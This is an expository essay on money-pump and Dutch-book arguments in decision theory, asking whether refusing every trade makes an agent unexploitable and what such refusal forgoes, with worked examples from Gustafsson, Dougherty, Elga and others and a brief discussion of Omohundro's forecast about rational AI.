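# Refusing all trades: what it costs an agent to be unexploitable

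## What are money pumps, and what is blanket refusal?

In decision theory, a money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves the agent with less than it could have kept for free. The agent can be anything that has preferences and acts on them, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Philosophers and economists have used money pumps since the 1950s to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. Since about 2007, writers on artificial intelligence have used them to predict how advanced machines will behave. One objection to both uses is that an agent that keeps losing money in trades could just stop trading. But it would then also give up everything it could gain from trade, which may be more than the losses it avoids.

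### Preferences that run in a circle

An agent that prefers X to Y ranks X higher and takes X when those are the only two options. Money pumps also need the assumption that the agent would give up at least some tiny amount to have X instead of Y, as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Without this assumption, an agent could escape every pump simply because it dislikes paying.

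Preferences are cyclic when they form a loop, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gustafsson gives an example that is easy to sympathise with. A coffee drinker has a sweet tooth, but she prefers less sugar when she cannot taste the difference. She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, but she can between one and three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

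The standard example of a money pump dates from 1955. In Gustafsson's version, a dean has three contracts for a candidate for a university job. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she gives up only $500 for a higher rank. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. The dean has already offered her A, and he now proposes some swaps, each for a small payment.

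| Swap | She gives up | She receives | She pays | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A (full, $5,000) | C (assistant, $6,000) | $20 | $20 |
| Second | C (assistant, $6,000) | B (associate, $5,500) | $20 | $40 |
| Third | B (associate, $5,500) | A (full, $5,000) | $20 | $60 |

She is holding her first contract again and has $60 less. The dean then offers her contract C. If her preferences stay the same, they will never give her a reason to stop trading, and at $60 a round, about 83 rounds will use up her first year's salary.

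Taking all three swaps is a dominated strategy, meaning that another available plan does better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The better plan here was to decline the swaps and keep contract A and the $60.

An agent can follow a dominated strategy even if nobody like the dean leads it there. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a trader, Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with, because she gave four apples for each orange and got back only two for one and three for the other. No single trade looks absurd, and people do trade at different rates on different days, but no one exchange rate between apples and oranges makes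 sense of all her trades. Like the candidate, she would have done better by making no trades.

### Omohundro's forecast

Steve Omohundro, whose company was then working on self-improving software, applied this reasoning to machines. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improvement would lead systems to converge on the design of the economists' rational agent. *The basic AI drives* (2008) extended the claim to sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design.

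He set out the reasoning most plainly in a conference talk, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). Almost any goal takes resources, which for Omohundro come down to space, time, matter and usable energy. A vulnerability is anything that burns up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. Cyclic preferences are the simplest example: someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley will spend the day driving round the bay. Other vulnerabilities involve chance, as when a bookmaker sells a gambler a set of bets that lose money however the roulette wheel spins. Omohundro then appealed to a theorem that he traced to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work of the 1940s. As he put it, an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximizer. (Philosophers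 contest the theorem in that form, partly because an agent may have preferential gaps, cases where it prefers neither of two options and still prefers neither after a slight improvement to one.)

A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected-utility maximizer always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose, using Yudkowsky's numbers, that an orange is worth two apples to an agent and a plum is worth half an apple. Somebody offers to take one apple from the agent and toss a fair coin, giving it an orange on heads and three plums on tails. Measured in apples, the offer is worth half of 2 plus half of 1.5, or 1.75. Keeping the apple is worth only 1, so the maximizer accepts.

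Omohundro argues that a machine would end up this way partly because of outside pressure. In the talk on his 2008 paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he pointed out that adversaries have an incentive to look for an agent's irrationalities and take its money, and that competing species do much the same to one another. But such pressure acts only on the flaws that competitors are exploiting at the time. In the 2007 talk he described a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Its ancestors had not lived among bumpers, so natural selection had not removed the flaw. A machine that can inspect its own design can search for every vulnerability it might have, including those that nobody has yet found, and remove them in advance.

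Omohundro's claim is conditional: the machine has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". The machine should therefore also consider whether a different repair would use fewer resources.

### Stopping instead of repairing

The candidate lost $60 because her preferences were cyclic and she was willing to trade on them. Omohundro's machines would prevent such a loss by removing the cycle, but she could prevent it equally well by keeping the cycle and refusing to trade.

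To break the cycle, the candidate has to give up at least one of three preferences she actually holds, and she can't tell from her losses which one to drop. Yudkowsky makes the same point about three pizza toppings, which can be ranked consistently in at least six ways, any of which would stop the losses. Whichever preference the candidate drops, she will later make some choice that she now thinks is wrong. Saying no to the dean is easier because she can keep all three preferences and doesn't even need to know that they are cyclic.

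*Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) collects several early versions of this escape. Frederic Schick suggested in 1986 that the victim might realize what is happening and turn down further deals. In 1990, Edward McClennen described a victim who resolves in advance to avoid any trades that would end in exploitation. David Lewis, writing about sets of bets that are certain to lose money overall, remarked that few swindlers are around to offer them, and that if you see one coming "you can refuse to do business with him". But he still thought that anyone open to such bets is irrational, whether or not someone ever profits from it, because they hold two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

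Lewis may well be right, but his complaint is about the agent's state of mind. Omohundro's forecast depends on losses, and an agent that refuses to trade suffers none of the losses a dealer could inflict. Losses seem to be what matters for predicting what a machine or a firm will do, or which ones will last.

Blanket refusal is the policy of declining every offer of a given kind without weighing its merits. An agent that studies the dean's proposal and turns it down as a bad deal is not practising blanket refusal. Neither is an agent that records its past trades and declines only the swap that would complete a circle.

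The broadest rule is to decline all offers. If the candidate follows it, she keeps contract A and her $60.

A narrower rule is to decline all unsolicited offers, as many people do with telephone salesmen. This works just as well as blanket refusal in the dean's office, since the dean proposes every swap. It also preserves much ordinary commerce, because the agent can still look for trades of its own. But the agent can still ruin itself through choices it initiates. Omohundro's driver went to Berkeley without anyone proposing it, and a candidate who asked the dean about contract C could start the whole circuit herself.

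The narrowest rule is to decline any offer the agent has met before. The dean's three swaps all differ, so the rule does nothing until he offers contract C for the second time. By then she has paid $60, but she will not pay $80, so the rule limits her loss to one cycle of swaps.

An agent that starts refusing trades late can lose more than the money it has already paid, as the original 1955 story shows. Mr. S. starts with the assistant professorship, pays $25 to move up to associate professor, and pays another $25 to move up to full professor. If he then catches on and walks out, he has spent $50 and holds a post he ranks below the one he started with, because he prefers the assistant professor's salary to the full professor's title. If he had refused every offer, he would still have the $50 and the post he prefers.

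### What a refusal gives up

The status quo is what an agent holds, or what happens to it, if it accepts no offers. An agent is unexploitable if no series of offers can leave it worse off than the status quo, by its own preferences. Gustafsson's test for exploitation uses nearly the same benchmark, comparing what the agent ends up with to what it would have had if it had refused all of the exploiter's offers. A blanket refuser always ends up with the status quo, so it can never do worse than the benchmark. The benchmark doesn't measure how much better off the agent could have been if it had accepted some offers.

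Suppose Ruth owns a bicycle that is worth $60 to her, and her neighbour Tom would pay up to $100 for it. If he buys it for $75, Ruth is better off by $15 and Tom by $25. The gains from trade are the total amount by which an exchange makes its parties better off than they would be without it, which here is $40. The price affects only how they split this total. At $90, Ruth would get $30 and Tom would get $10.

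Now suppose Ruth declines all offers. She keeps a bicycle worth $60 to her, and no one has cheated her. Her forgone value is what she would have gained under the best policy open to her, minus what she gains by refusing. If Tom would have paid at most $75, her forgone value is $15. If she could have held out for $90, it is $30. Tom also loses his share of the gains, which doesn't count towards Ruth's forgone value but is part of their combined loss from her policy.

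If Ruth is also the candidate in the dean's office, her preferences about contracts form a cycle, but her preferences about bicycles are consistent. A blanket rule makes her refuse both trades. Refusing the dean saves her $60 a lap, but four refused bicycle sales at $15 each cancel the saving from one lap. Her best available policy would be to refuse the dean's circuit of trades and sell the bicycle.

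By refusing every trade, the candidate in the dean's office would have missed an improvement. She prefers C to A and is willing to pay $20 to switch, so the first swap on its own left her better off by her own ranking. The trouble began with the second swap. Someone who foresaw the whole sequence could take C and stop there, although Gustafsson also constructs pumps that exploit agents with foresight.

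It is hard to say how much she gave up by refusing all three swaps. Offered all three contracts at once, she would have no favourite, because for each one there is another she prefers. Without a best outcome, there is no best policy to compare her refusal with. Forgone value therefore has no clear meaning within a cycle, or at least none based on the agent's own preferences. It does have a clear meaning when the agent's preferences contain no cycle, as in the bicycle example, or when an observer just counts the money.

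The case for blanket refusal depends on how much value an agent forgoes compared with the losses it prevents, and on whether competition selects against agents that forgo it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that competition may, over time, select for agents that look like maximizers of some objective even though nobody designed them that way. It is less obvious how competition would select against an agent that refuses to trade. Omohundro's adversaries take money from irrational agents by trading with them, so they can't take any this way from an agent that won't trade. If competition removes such an agent, it probably does so through market selection, in which wealth moves towards agents whose policies make it grow faster. The refuser would keep everything it had while other agents grew richer.

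## Does refusing every offer make an agent unexploitable?

Refusing every offer protects an agent even against the money pumps that philosophers have designed to exploit agents who foresee them. But the agent has to turn down things it would rather have, and the policy protects it only if it loses nothing by keeping what it holds.

### Looking ahead in the dean's office

The candidate in the dean's office lost $60 because she judged each swap as if it were the only one. Gustafsson thinks this shows little about her preferences, because the dean knew which offers were coming and she didn't, and anyone can lose to a person who knows more. So in *Money-Pump Arguments* he assumes that the victim knows all the offers in advance, and he draws each pump as a decision tree, a diagram of every choice the agent might face and where each one leads. The agent can then use backward induction. It works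 out what it would do at the last offer, takes that as given when it considers the offer before, and repeats this until it reaches the first.

As before, the candidate prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, and she starts with A. To keep the trees simple, only one swap costs money. A− stands for contract A with $20 less. She still prefers A− to B, but prefers C to A−.

In the Standard Money Pump, the dean offers the agent C for A, then B for C, then A− for B, and stops as soon as she declines. At the third offer, she would take A− over B. So at the second offer, accepting leads to A− and declining leaves her with C, which she prefers. At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to C, which she prefers to keeping A. She accepts the first swap, declines the second and keeps contract C, having paid nothing.

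In *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), the philosopher Tom Dougherty calls this kind of escape the foresight response. Schick's victim, who catches on and stops trading, is an example. Dougherty points out that the response works only if declining an offer makes the dealer go away.

Wlodek Rabinowicz therefore imagined a more persistent dealer. In Gustafsson's version, the Money Pump with Repeated Offers, the dean makes exactly three offers. If the candidate holds A he offers C, if she holds C he offers B, and if she holds B he offers A−. If she declines, his next offer is the same. She will accept the last offer whatever she holds, because he always offers something she prefers to what she has. If she has accepted the first offer and holds C, accepting the second leads to A− and declining it leads to B, so she accepts. If she has declined the first offer, accepting it the second time leads to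 B and declining it again leads to C, so she accepts and ends up with B. Her first choice is therefore between A− and B. She prefers A−, so she accepts all three offers and pays $20 for the contract she started with, even though she foresaw every step.

This reasoning has a gap. The candidate has to predict what she would do after turning down a swap she should have accepted, and someone who has just made a mistake may not trust herself to choose well next time. Dougherty adds that by the third offer she could have made two such mistakes in a row, which would start to look like a habit. Gustafsson agrees that the worry is serious and shows that if she expects to make certain mistakes, she will decline the first offer.

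Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump avoids the problem, because accepting any offer ends the dealing. The dean first offers A− for A, which amounts to asking for $20. If she declines, he offers B for A, and if she declines that, he offers C for A. She would accept the last offer, so the second is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A− and B, so she takes A− and hands over the $20. In effect, she pays the dean to stop her from accepting B later. Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which the same reasoning costs her more than $1,000,000.

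The table shows where three kinds of candidate finish, all with the same cyclic preferences.

| Pump | Judges each offer on its own | Uses backward induction | Refuses every offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A−, $20 poorer | C, pays nothing | A, pays nothing |
| Repeated offers | A−, $20 poorer | A−, $20 poorer | A, pays nothing |
| Upfront | C, pays nothing | A−, $20 poorer | A, pays nothing |

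Foresight protects the candidate in the first pump but harms her in the third, where a short-sighted candidate would have rejected the dean's first two offers as plainly bad and left with C. Only a candidate who refuses every offer pays nothing in all three pumps. She also pays nothing in the $1,000,000 version, because Gustafsson's test for exploitation uses refusing every offer as its benchmark. Any pump that passes the test must therefore let someone who always refuses avoid exploitation.

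More selective defences don't have this guarantee. Gustafsson discusses one called self-regulation, which means avoiding any step that might lead to an outcome you wouldn't have picked from the full list at the start. It would make the candidate decline the dean's first request in the Upfront Money Pump, but Gustafsson also describes a pump that works against self-regulation. Suppose she holds a sealed envelope with an equal chance of containing A, B or C. The dean announces that once she opens it, he will offer to exchange her contract for the one she likes better, for $2. Alternatively, she can pay him $1 now to not make the offer. She knows she would accept the exchange, which would leave her with the same equal chance of each contract, minus $2. So she pays the $1. Self-regulation can't help her because both options are worse than the envelope she already has. An agent who refuses every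 offer would keep the envelope and pay nothing.

Refusal also works against money pumps that don't involve a cycle. In Armstrong's *Money pumping* (2009), the victim holds a lottery ticket and has inconsistent preferences about risk. Before the draw, a dealer offers a contract to swap whatever prize the ticket wins for a different one, and the victim accepts because they like the gamble. After the draw, the victim prefers the original prize and swaps back. The dealer can charge for these swaps. Armstrong notes that someone who anticipates this can behave consistently without having consistent preferences. Someone who refuses both deals doesn't need that foresight. They may still draw a poor prize, but they would have drawn the same one without the dealer.

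### Turning down what one prefers

The last offer in the Upfront Money Pump is simply a choice between A and C. The refuser prefers C and can have it for free, but she declines it. She does the same at the last of the repeated offers. In the Standard Money Pump, she does worse by her own ranking than the candidate who looked ahead and left with C.

Gustafsson thinks this makes refusal a poor defence of cyclic preferences. An agent's preferences are supposed to cover everything it cares about, so if the candidate prefers C, all things considered, she has no reason left for declining it. He considers several ways round this. She might change her preferences when she adopts the policy and rank A first, but then her preferences would no longer be cyclic and, as he puts it, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". She might come to care about sticking to her plan for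 its own sake, but Gustafsson replies that by the last offer, whatever reasons she had for the plan no longer apply.

Or she might make herself unable to accept. Gustafsson objects that his decision trees don't include this option, and that it could cost money. If binding herself costs $30 and the dean wants only $20, she would rather pay the dean.

Most of these objections, like Lewis's complaint, are about the refuser's state of mind, so she could keep her money even if they are right. The point about cost does affect what she ends up with, because refusal is free only for an agent that already has the policy or can adopt it for nothing.

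Refusing every offer is also only a policy. The candidate's preferences are still cyclic, and if she suspends the rule for an afternoon, the dean can start exploiting her again. (Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, has proposed a milder policy that rules out only options worse than one the agent has already turned down.) Levy applies Lewis's remark about swindlers to money pumps, saying that a little forethought removes the danger but not the irrationality. That seems right, so an observer can infer very little about whether an agent's preferences are consistent from the fact that it has never lost money.

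### Dougherty's deluxe money pump

Dougherty designed his pump for people who would refuse to trade at all. His victim, Jones, prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has one pint of each. An ice-cream seller, Mr Whippee, announces three swaps. He will give her a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and a little money, then a pint of chocolate for a pint of strawberry, and then a pint of vanilla for a pint of chocolate. Because she already has all three flavours, she can accept or decline each swap regardless of what she does about the others, which gives eight outcomes.

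| Second and third swaps | If she accepts the first swap | If she declines the first swap |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less the payment | 2 vanilla, 0 strawberry, 1 chocolate |
| Accepts only the second | 0 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, less the payment | 1 vanilla, 0 strawberry, 2 chocolate |
| Accepts only the third | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, 0 chocolate, less the payment | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 0 chocolate |
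| Declines both | 0 vanilla, 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less the payment | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

In every row, accepting the first swap gives Jones one more strawberry and one less vanilla, for a payment she thinks worth making. So she should accept it whatever she expects to do later. The same reasoning applies to the second and third swaps, so she accepts all three and ends up with the pints she started with and less money. Seeing this in advance doesn't help her, because declining the first swap would only move her from the left outcome in the top row to the right one, which she likes less. Dougherty's argument doesn't use backward induction, so it doesn't depend on whether Jones would trust herself after a mistake.

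A committed refuser finishes in the bottom right-hand cell, with three pints and all her money. Dougherty argues that she won't stay there. His argument assumes that her three decisions don't influence one another, which he says holds if her choices don't change her later preferences and she makes each choice solely on the basis of her preferences. The refuser doesn't meet the second condition, because she decides by a rule. Dougherty grants that if declining the first swap caused Jones to decline the others, she should compare accepting all three with declining all three, and decline.

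The refuser's case is a little different from that one, since her policy causes all her refusals, rather than the first causing the next. If she takes it as settled at the first swap that she will decline the other two, she is choosing within the bottom row, and she would rather have the extra strawberry. At every swap, she prefers to make an exception just this once. If she makes one every time, she will accept all three swaps and end up paying Mr Whippee. But if she is choosing between always refusing and always following her preferences, she is comparing the bottom right-hand cell with the top left-hand one, and refusing is better by the amount of the payment.

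So the deluxe pump works on someone who refuses because she has thought about each trade, but not on someone who refuses without thinking. It also applies to fewer cases than Gustafsson's pumps. Dougherty assumes that Jones's tastes stay the same however much of each flavour she has, and he admits that he has no answer to a person whose preferences are cyclic for single pints but consistent once she has two or more. His reasoning also doesn't cover goods that can't be held together, as when the dean's candidate can't be a full, an associate and an assistant professor at once.

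### Refusing only some offers

An exploiter can get round the narrower rules, which cover only repeated or unsolicited offers.

A rule against accepting repeated offers protects a candidate in the Money Pump with Repeated Offers, if she also looks ahead. Each refusal is final because she will automatically decline the same offer when it comes back. The pump then becomes the standard one, and she leaves with contract C without paying. The rule doesn't help in the Upfront Money Pump, because the dean's three offers all differ and she pays at the first.

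The dean can also use accomplices. If the rule covers only repeat offers from the same person, his deputy can make his offer again, and the candidate is back to paying $20. Thirty colleagues who each propose one swap can also take a short-sighted candidate around the original circuit ten times, at $60 a lap, without any of them making a second offer. She might tighten the rule to cover any offer with the same terms, whoever makes it, but the colleagues can then change the terms slightly, by adding a better parking space or charging $19 instead of $20. To stop that, she would have to decline anything that resembles an earlier offer, including many good offers.

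A rule against unsolicited offers fails if the exploiter can get the agent to ask for the trades. Suppose the dean pins a price list to his door for exchanging A for C, C for B and B for A, at $20 each. The candidate reads it, sees that she would prefer C to her A, and asks to trade. She makes every request herself, so the rule never applies. She could treat the list as an unsolicited offer, but then she would have to treat every shop window as one too, and if she refused those as well, she would be close to refusing everything.

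An agent can also limit her losses without refusing any offer. Dougherty's standard story lets Jones name her own price, and he notes in passing that she could pay $1 on the first round, 50 cents on the second, 25 cents on the third, and so on. Her total loss would stay below $2 however long the seller persisted. To rule this out, Dougherty has to stipulate that the price stays where she first set it.

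### Bets that nobody can refuse

A Dutch book, a close relative of the money pump, is a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a loss. Suppose a racegoer thinks Red and Blue each have a 40% chance of winning a race, but that there is only a 60% chance that one of them will win. A bookmaker sells her two bets for 40 cents each, one that pays $1 if Red wins and one that pays $1 if Blue wins. He then buys from her, for 60 cents, a bet that pays him $1 if either wins. She is now 20 cents down and will stay 20 cents down whatever happens, because she collects $1 and owes $1 if Red or Blue wins, and nobody owes anything if neither does.

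Philosophers have often replied that she could refuse to bet. Christensen (1996) reports critics who point out that no clever bookmaker both knows their degrees of belief and can force them to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* likewise grants that an agent can always prevent a sure loss by refusing. But if the bets were reversed, refusing would also make her miss a certain gain of 20 cents. Nor does she need to refuse all three bets to avoid a sure loss. Schwarz, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, observes that someone who cares about the total result has no clear reason to make every bet in the set. If she declines only the last one, she has made an ordinary gamble, paying 80 cents for a chance of $1.

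Bruno de Finetti, who developed the theory in Italy in the late 1920s, used a set-up in which the agent can't refuse to bet. In Gillies's account in *The subjective theory*, a psychologist wants to measure how strongly someone believes that an event will happen. The subject names a rate, and the psychologist then chooses the size of the bet and which side the subject must take. If the racegoer says 40% for Red, she may have to buy the $1 bet for 40 cents or sell it for 40 cents. Because she doesn't know which, she does best to give her real opinion. But if her rates are inconsistent, the psychologist can make a Dutch book against her that she can't refuse.

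The compulsion is there to make the measurement possible, and Gillies remarks that the experiment could hardly be done with a subject totally averse to it. He compares the subject to a jobber, a dealer in shares, who must name a price before learning whether the customer wants to buy or sell. Real jobbers quote one price for buying and another for selling. The gap gives the dealer a margin, which is the least benefit, by its own estimate, that an agent demands before it will trade. If the racegoer insisted on a margin of 7 cents a bet, she would pay 33 cents each for the bets on Red and Blue and charge 67 cents for the third, so the same three bets would earn her a cent. She would refuse only trades at prices less than 7 cents from her own estimate of a fair price.

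Even someone who has to bet at a single rate needn't change her beliefs. She can announce 40% for Red, 40% for Blue and 80% for either, while privately still believing that the chance of either is 60%. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the general point that inconsistent beliefs may be reasonable even when announcing inconsistent odds would be foolish.

Frank Ramsey, who arrived at much the same theory in Cambridge in 1926, thought betting was impossible to avoid. "All our lives we are in a sense betting," he wrote. Anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run, and someone who doubted it enough would decline the bet and stay at home. But if the train does run, the person who stayed at home has missed it, so declining the bet amounts to taking the other side. An agent who refuses every offer still has to make choices like this one.

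This limits what refusal can do, though perhaps less than Ramsey's remark suggests. Unlike a bookmaker, who picks the bets that will cost the racegoer most, the railway doesn't draw up its timetable to take advantage of her beliefs. Inconsistent beliefs will leave her worse off in ordinary life only where circumstances happen to make them harmful.

### When the status quo is not safe

An agent can refuse every offer only if she has a status quo to keep. Levy discusses a case from Gustafsson (2013) that has no status quo. All three contracts are available at once, and the candidate must take one but has no favourite. Levy thinks she can choose at random or compare all three afresh, since her preferences between pairs needn't settle what she wants from a set of three. She loses no money in this case, but with no offers to decline, her policy of refusal doesn't determine which contract to take.

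More often there is a status quo and somebody can make it worse. Suppose the dean says that he will withdraw contract A unless she pays him $20. If she refuses, she gives up a $5,000 salary to save $20. Strictly speaking she is still unexploitable, because accepting nothing now means having no job, and that is what she ends up with. The guarantee is worth having only when accepting nothing leaves the agent about as well off as it was before anyone approached it.

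Against threats, a reputation for refusing may be better protection than the refusal itself. If the dean knows that a candidate never pays, he has nothing to gain by threatening her, and he would lose a professor if he carried out the threat. If she does pay, he may threaten her again. But her reputation protects her only if he knows about it before he makes the threat and would mind losing her. If he doesn't know, or has already committed himself to carrying out the threat, she loses the post.

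An agent that refuses every offer can lose value without being exploited, because the things it keeps may become worth less over time. If Jones has no freezer, her three pints will be worthless by the evening, so she would do better to sell them at almost any price. Money loses value more slowly, but if prices rise by 3% a year, $100 in a drawer will buy in ten years what $74 buys today.

Under an opt-out contract, silence counts as acceptance. Suppose the dean writes that he will charge the candidate 50 cents for reviewing her contract unless she objects by Friday. She will pay if her policy is to ignore all offers, but if her policy is to decline them, she has to write back, which takes time and a stamp. Ramsey worried that bets for very small sums would measure beliefs badly because people are reluctant "to bother about trifles", and the dean is relying on the same reluctance. If each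 objection costs her $1 in time and postage, a hundred such letters will cost her $100 if she objects to them all and $50 if she ignores them.

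## Is missing a sure gain as irrational as taking a sure loss?

A sure gain is an available set of trades or bets that leaves the agent better off whatever happens. If an agent has $100, taking a sure loss of $5 leaves her with $95 instead of $100, and refusing a sure gain of $5 leaves her with $100 instead of $105. Both are dominated strategies, but philosophers have traditionally used only the sure loss as a test of rationality.

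### Dutch Books and Good Books

The racegoer's certain loss on Red and Blue illustrates the Dutch Book theorem. Probabilities must obey three rules: none is negative, a certainty gets 100%, and the chance that one of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their separate chances. If someone's betting rates break these rules, there is a set of bets, each fair by her own rates, that together guarantee her a loss. A fair bet has an expected value of zero (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so she has no objection to taking either side. A companion theorem shows that this can't happen to someone whose rates obey the rules.

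In *Scotching Dutch Books?* (2005), the philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that if someone's betting rates break the rules, there is also a set of bets, each fair by their own rates, that together guarantee them a gain. Such a set is called a Good Book. To make one for the racegoer, the bookmaker only has to reverse his three bets. She then sells him the bets on Red and Blue for 40 cents each, buys the bet on either horse for 60 cents, and is certain to gain 20 cents.

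The flaw that exposes her to a sure loss also exposes her to a sure gain. She is equally happy to take either side of a bet she considers fair, so if a set of such bets guarantees her a loss, taking the opposite side of each guarantees her a gain. If the loss counts against her beliefs, it isn't obvious why the gain doesn't count in their favour.

One defence of the Dutch Book argument is that many people want to take the racegoer's money and few want to give her theirs. That is probably true, since whoever offers a Good Book loses whatever she gains. But the argument was supposed to reveal a fault in the beliefs themselves, and this defence makes it depend on who lives near her. If most of the bookmakers in her town were careless, the same reasoning would favour inconsistent beliefs.

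Hájek's repair is to consider all the bets that the agent regards as "fair-or-favorable", not just the exactly fair ones. This is closer to how people bet, since someone who would pay 40 cents for a bet would be glad to pay 30. The Dutch Book theorem still holds. Inconsistent rates still lead to sure losses, because fair bets still qualify. Consistent probabilities still prevent sure losses, because a set of bets that loses in every case has a negative expected value by the agent's probabilities, which is impossible if none of the individual bets does.

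Sure gains, however, are no longer a sign of inconsistency. Suppose another racegoer gives Red and Blue a 40% chance each, and so correctly gives an 80% chance that one of them wins. If the bookmaker offers her the Good Book, she regards the separate bets on Red and Blue as fair and the bet on either winning as a bargain, so she accepts all three and gains 20 cents for certain. Anyone can make a sure gain in this way when somebody else misprices the bets, although only inconsistent agents are open to sure losses.

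This rescues the Dutch Book argument as a test of beliefs. But an agent whose beliefs pass the test can still miss a sure gain by refusing to bet, and neither theorem shows whether that is a mistake.

### Probabilities that cover a range

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argued that missing a sure gain is as irrational as taking a sure loss. He was arguing against imprecise probability, the view that a degree of belief can be a range of numbers instead of a single one. In his example, a stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 18% or 54%, seems arbitrary. Many philosophers would therefore prefer a range, such as "between 10% and 80%", because they think the evidence is too thin for even a cleverer person to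 support an exact figure.

Formally, the agent's opinion is a set of probability functions, each of which assigns an exact probability to every claim. Mahtani's handbook chapter *Imprecise Probabilities* describes one way to picture the set, as a group of avatars. One avatar thinks the chance of toothpaste is exactly 10%, another thinks exactly 80%, and others hold the views in between.

Imprecise probabilities can also explain choices that no exact probabilities fit. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* describes a case from Daniel Ellsberg (1961). A third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are yellow or black in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on yellow, but they would also rather bet on "yellow or black" than on "red or black". The first choice suggests that they think red is likelier than yellow, and the second suggests the reverse.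 An agent who has a wide range of probabilities for yellow, and judges each bet by its worst case, makes both choices. Red has a known chance of one third, while yellow might have none. "Yellow or black" has a known chance of two thirds, while "red or black" might have only one third.

### Elga's two bets

Let H be some claim, say that it will rain tomorrow. Someone offers the agent Bet A and, as soon as she answers, Bet B.

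| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Loses $10 | Wins $15 |
| Bet B | Wins $15 | Loses $10 |
| Both | Gains $5 | Gains $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

If p is the probability of H, Bet A has an expected value of 15(1 − p) − 10p, or 15 − 25p dollars. Bet B has an expected value of 15p − 10(1 − p), or 25p − 10 dollars. An agent with an exact probability for H therefore refuses Bet A only if p is at least 60%, and refuses Bet B only if p is at most 40%. Since p can't meet both conditions, she never refuses both bets.

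Now suppose that her probability for H is the whole range from 10% to 80%.

| Probability of H | Expected value of Bet A | Expected value of Bet B | Expected value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 |
| 40% | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| 60% | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| 80% | −$5 | $10 | $5 |

A cautious agent might judge each bet by its lowest expected value across her range of probabilities. That is −$5 for Bet A, at 80%, and −$7.50 for Bet B, at 10%. Refusing a bet is worth $0, so if she considers each bet on its own, she refuses both and misses the guaranteed $5 she would have made by taking them together.

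Each refusal makes sense by itself, but the two rely on incompatible probabilities. She turns down Bet A because the chance of rain might be as high as 80%, and Bet B because it might be as low as 10%. Her worst cases for the two bets add up to −$12.50, although the bets together are worth $5 whatever the chance of rain.

In terms of prices, taking Bet A is like selling, for $15, a ticket that pays $25 if it rains, and taking Bet B is like buying the same ticket for $10. So the agent can buy at 40 cents per dollar of payout and sell at 60. The cautious rule lets her buy only below 10 cents and sell only above 80, so she misses any sure gain that fits between those two prices. On a $25 ticket, she could miss almost $17.50. With a range of 45% to 55%, she would accept both bets, and the most she could miss on a $25 ticket would be about $2.50. A blanket refuser can miss more than an agent with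 any range, since she would turn down even a free ticket.

### Defending the refusal

Elga claims that any perfectly rational agent would accept at least one of the bets, provided that she knows both are coming, her opinion about H doesn't change, and she cares only about money and values every dollar equally. He doesn't say that she must accept both. If she thinks the chance of rain is exactly 70%, Bet B alone is worth $7.50 to her, which is better than the certain $5 she would get from accepting both.

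His reason is that refusing both bets leaves her worse off than accepting both, whatever the weather, and she can see this in advance. He offers no further argument to anyone who still thinks the refusal is rational, and writes, "I can only ask you to vividly imagine a case". Chandler objects that this is not enough to refute a whole theory of belief. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, thinks no argument is necessary, because refusing both would just be "a stupid thing to do".

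Some experts on imprecise probability still accept refusing both bets. Leaving aside some further conditions, Isaac Levi's rule permits any choice that has the highest expected value according to at least one probability function in the agent's set. Each bet is then optional, so the agent may refuse both Bet A and Bet B. Elga reports that Levi recognised this and accepted it. Levi thought that an agent need not use the same probability for two different decisions, and that requiring this would make people's judgements too rigid over time. Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at odds of 1 to 2. Seidenfeld wrote that he was "sure that cowards may be rational", though he couldn't say whether such a refusal was cowardice.

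Levi's view is plausible for decisions years apart. It is much harder to accept when the bets come seconds apart, concern the same rain, and add up to a total the agent already knows. She has no reason to prefer $0 to $5, even though she may have a reason to refuse each bet.

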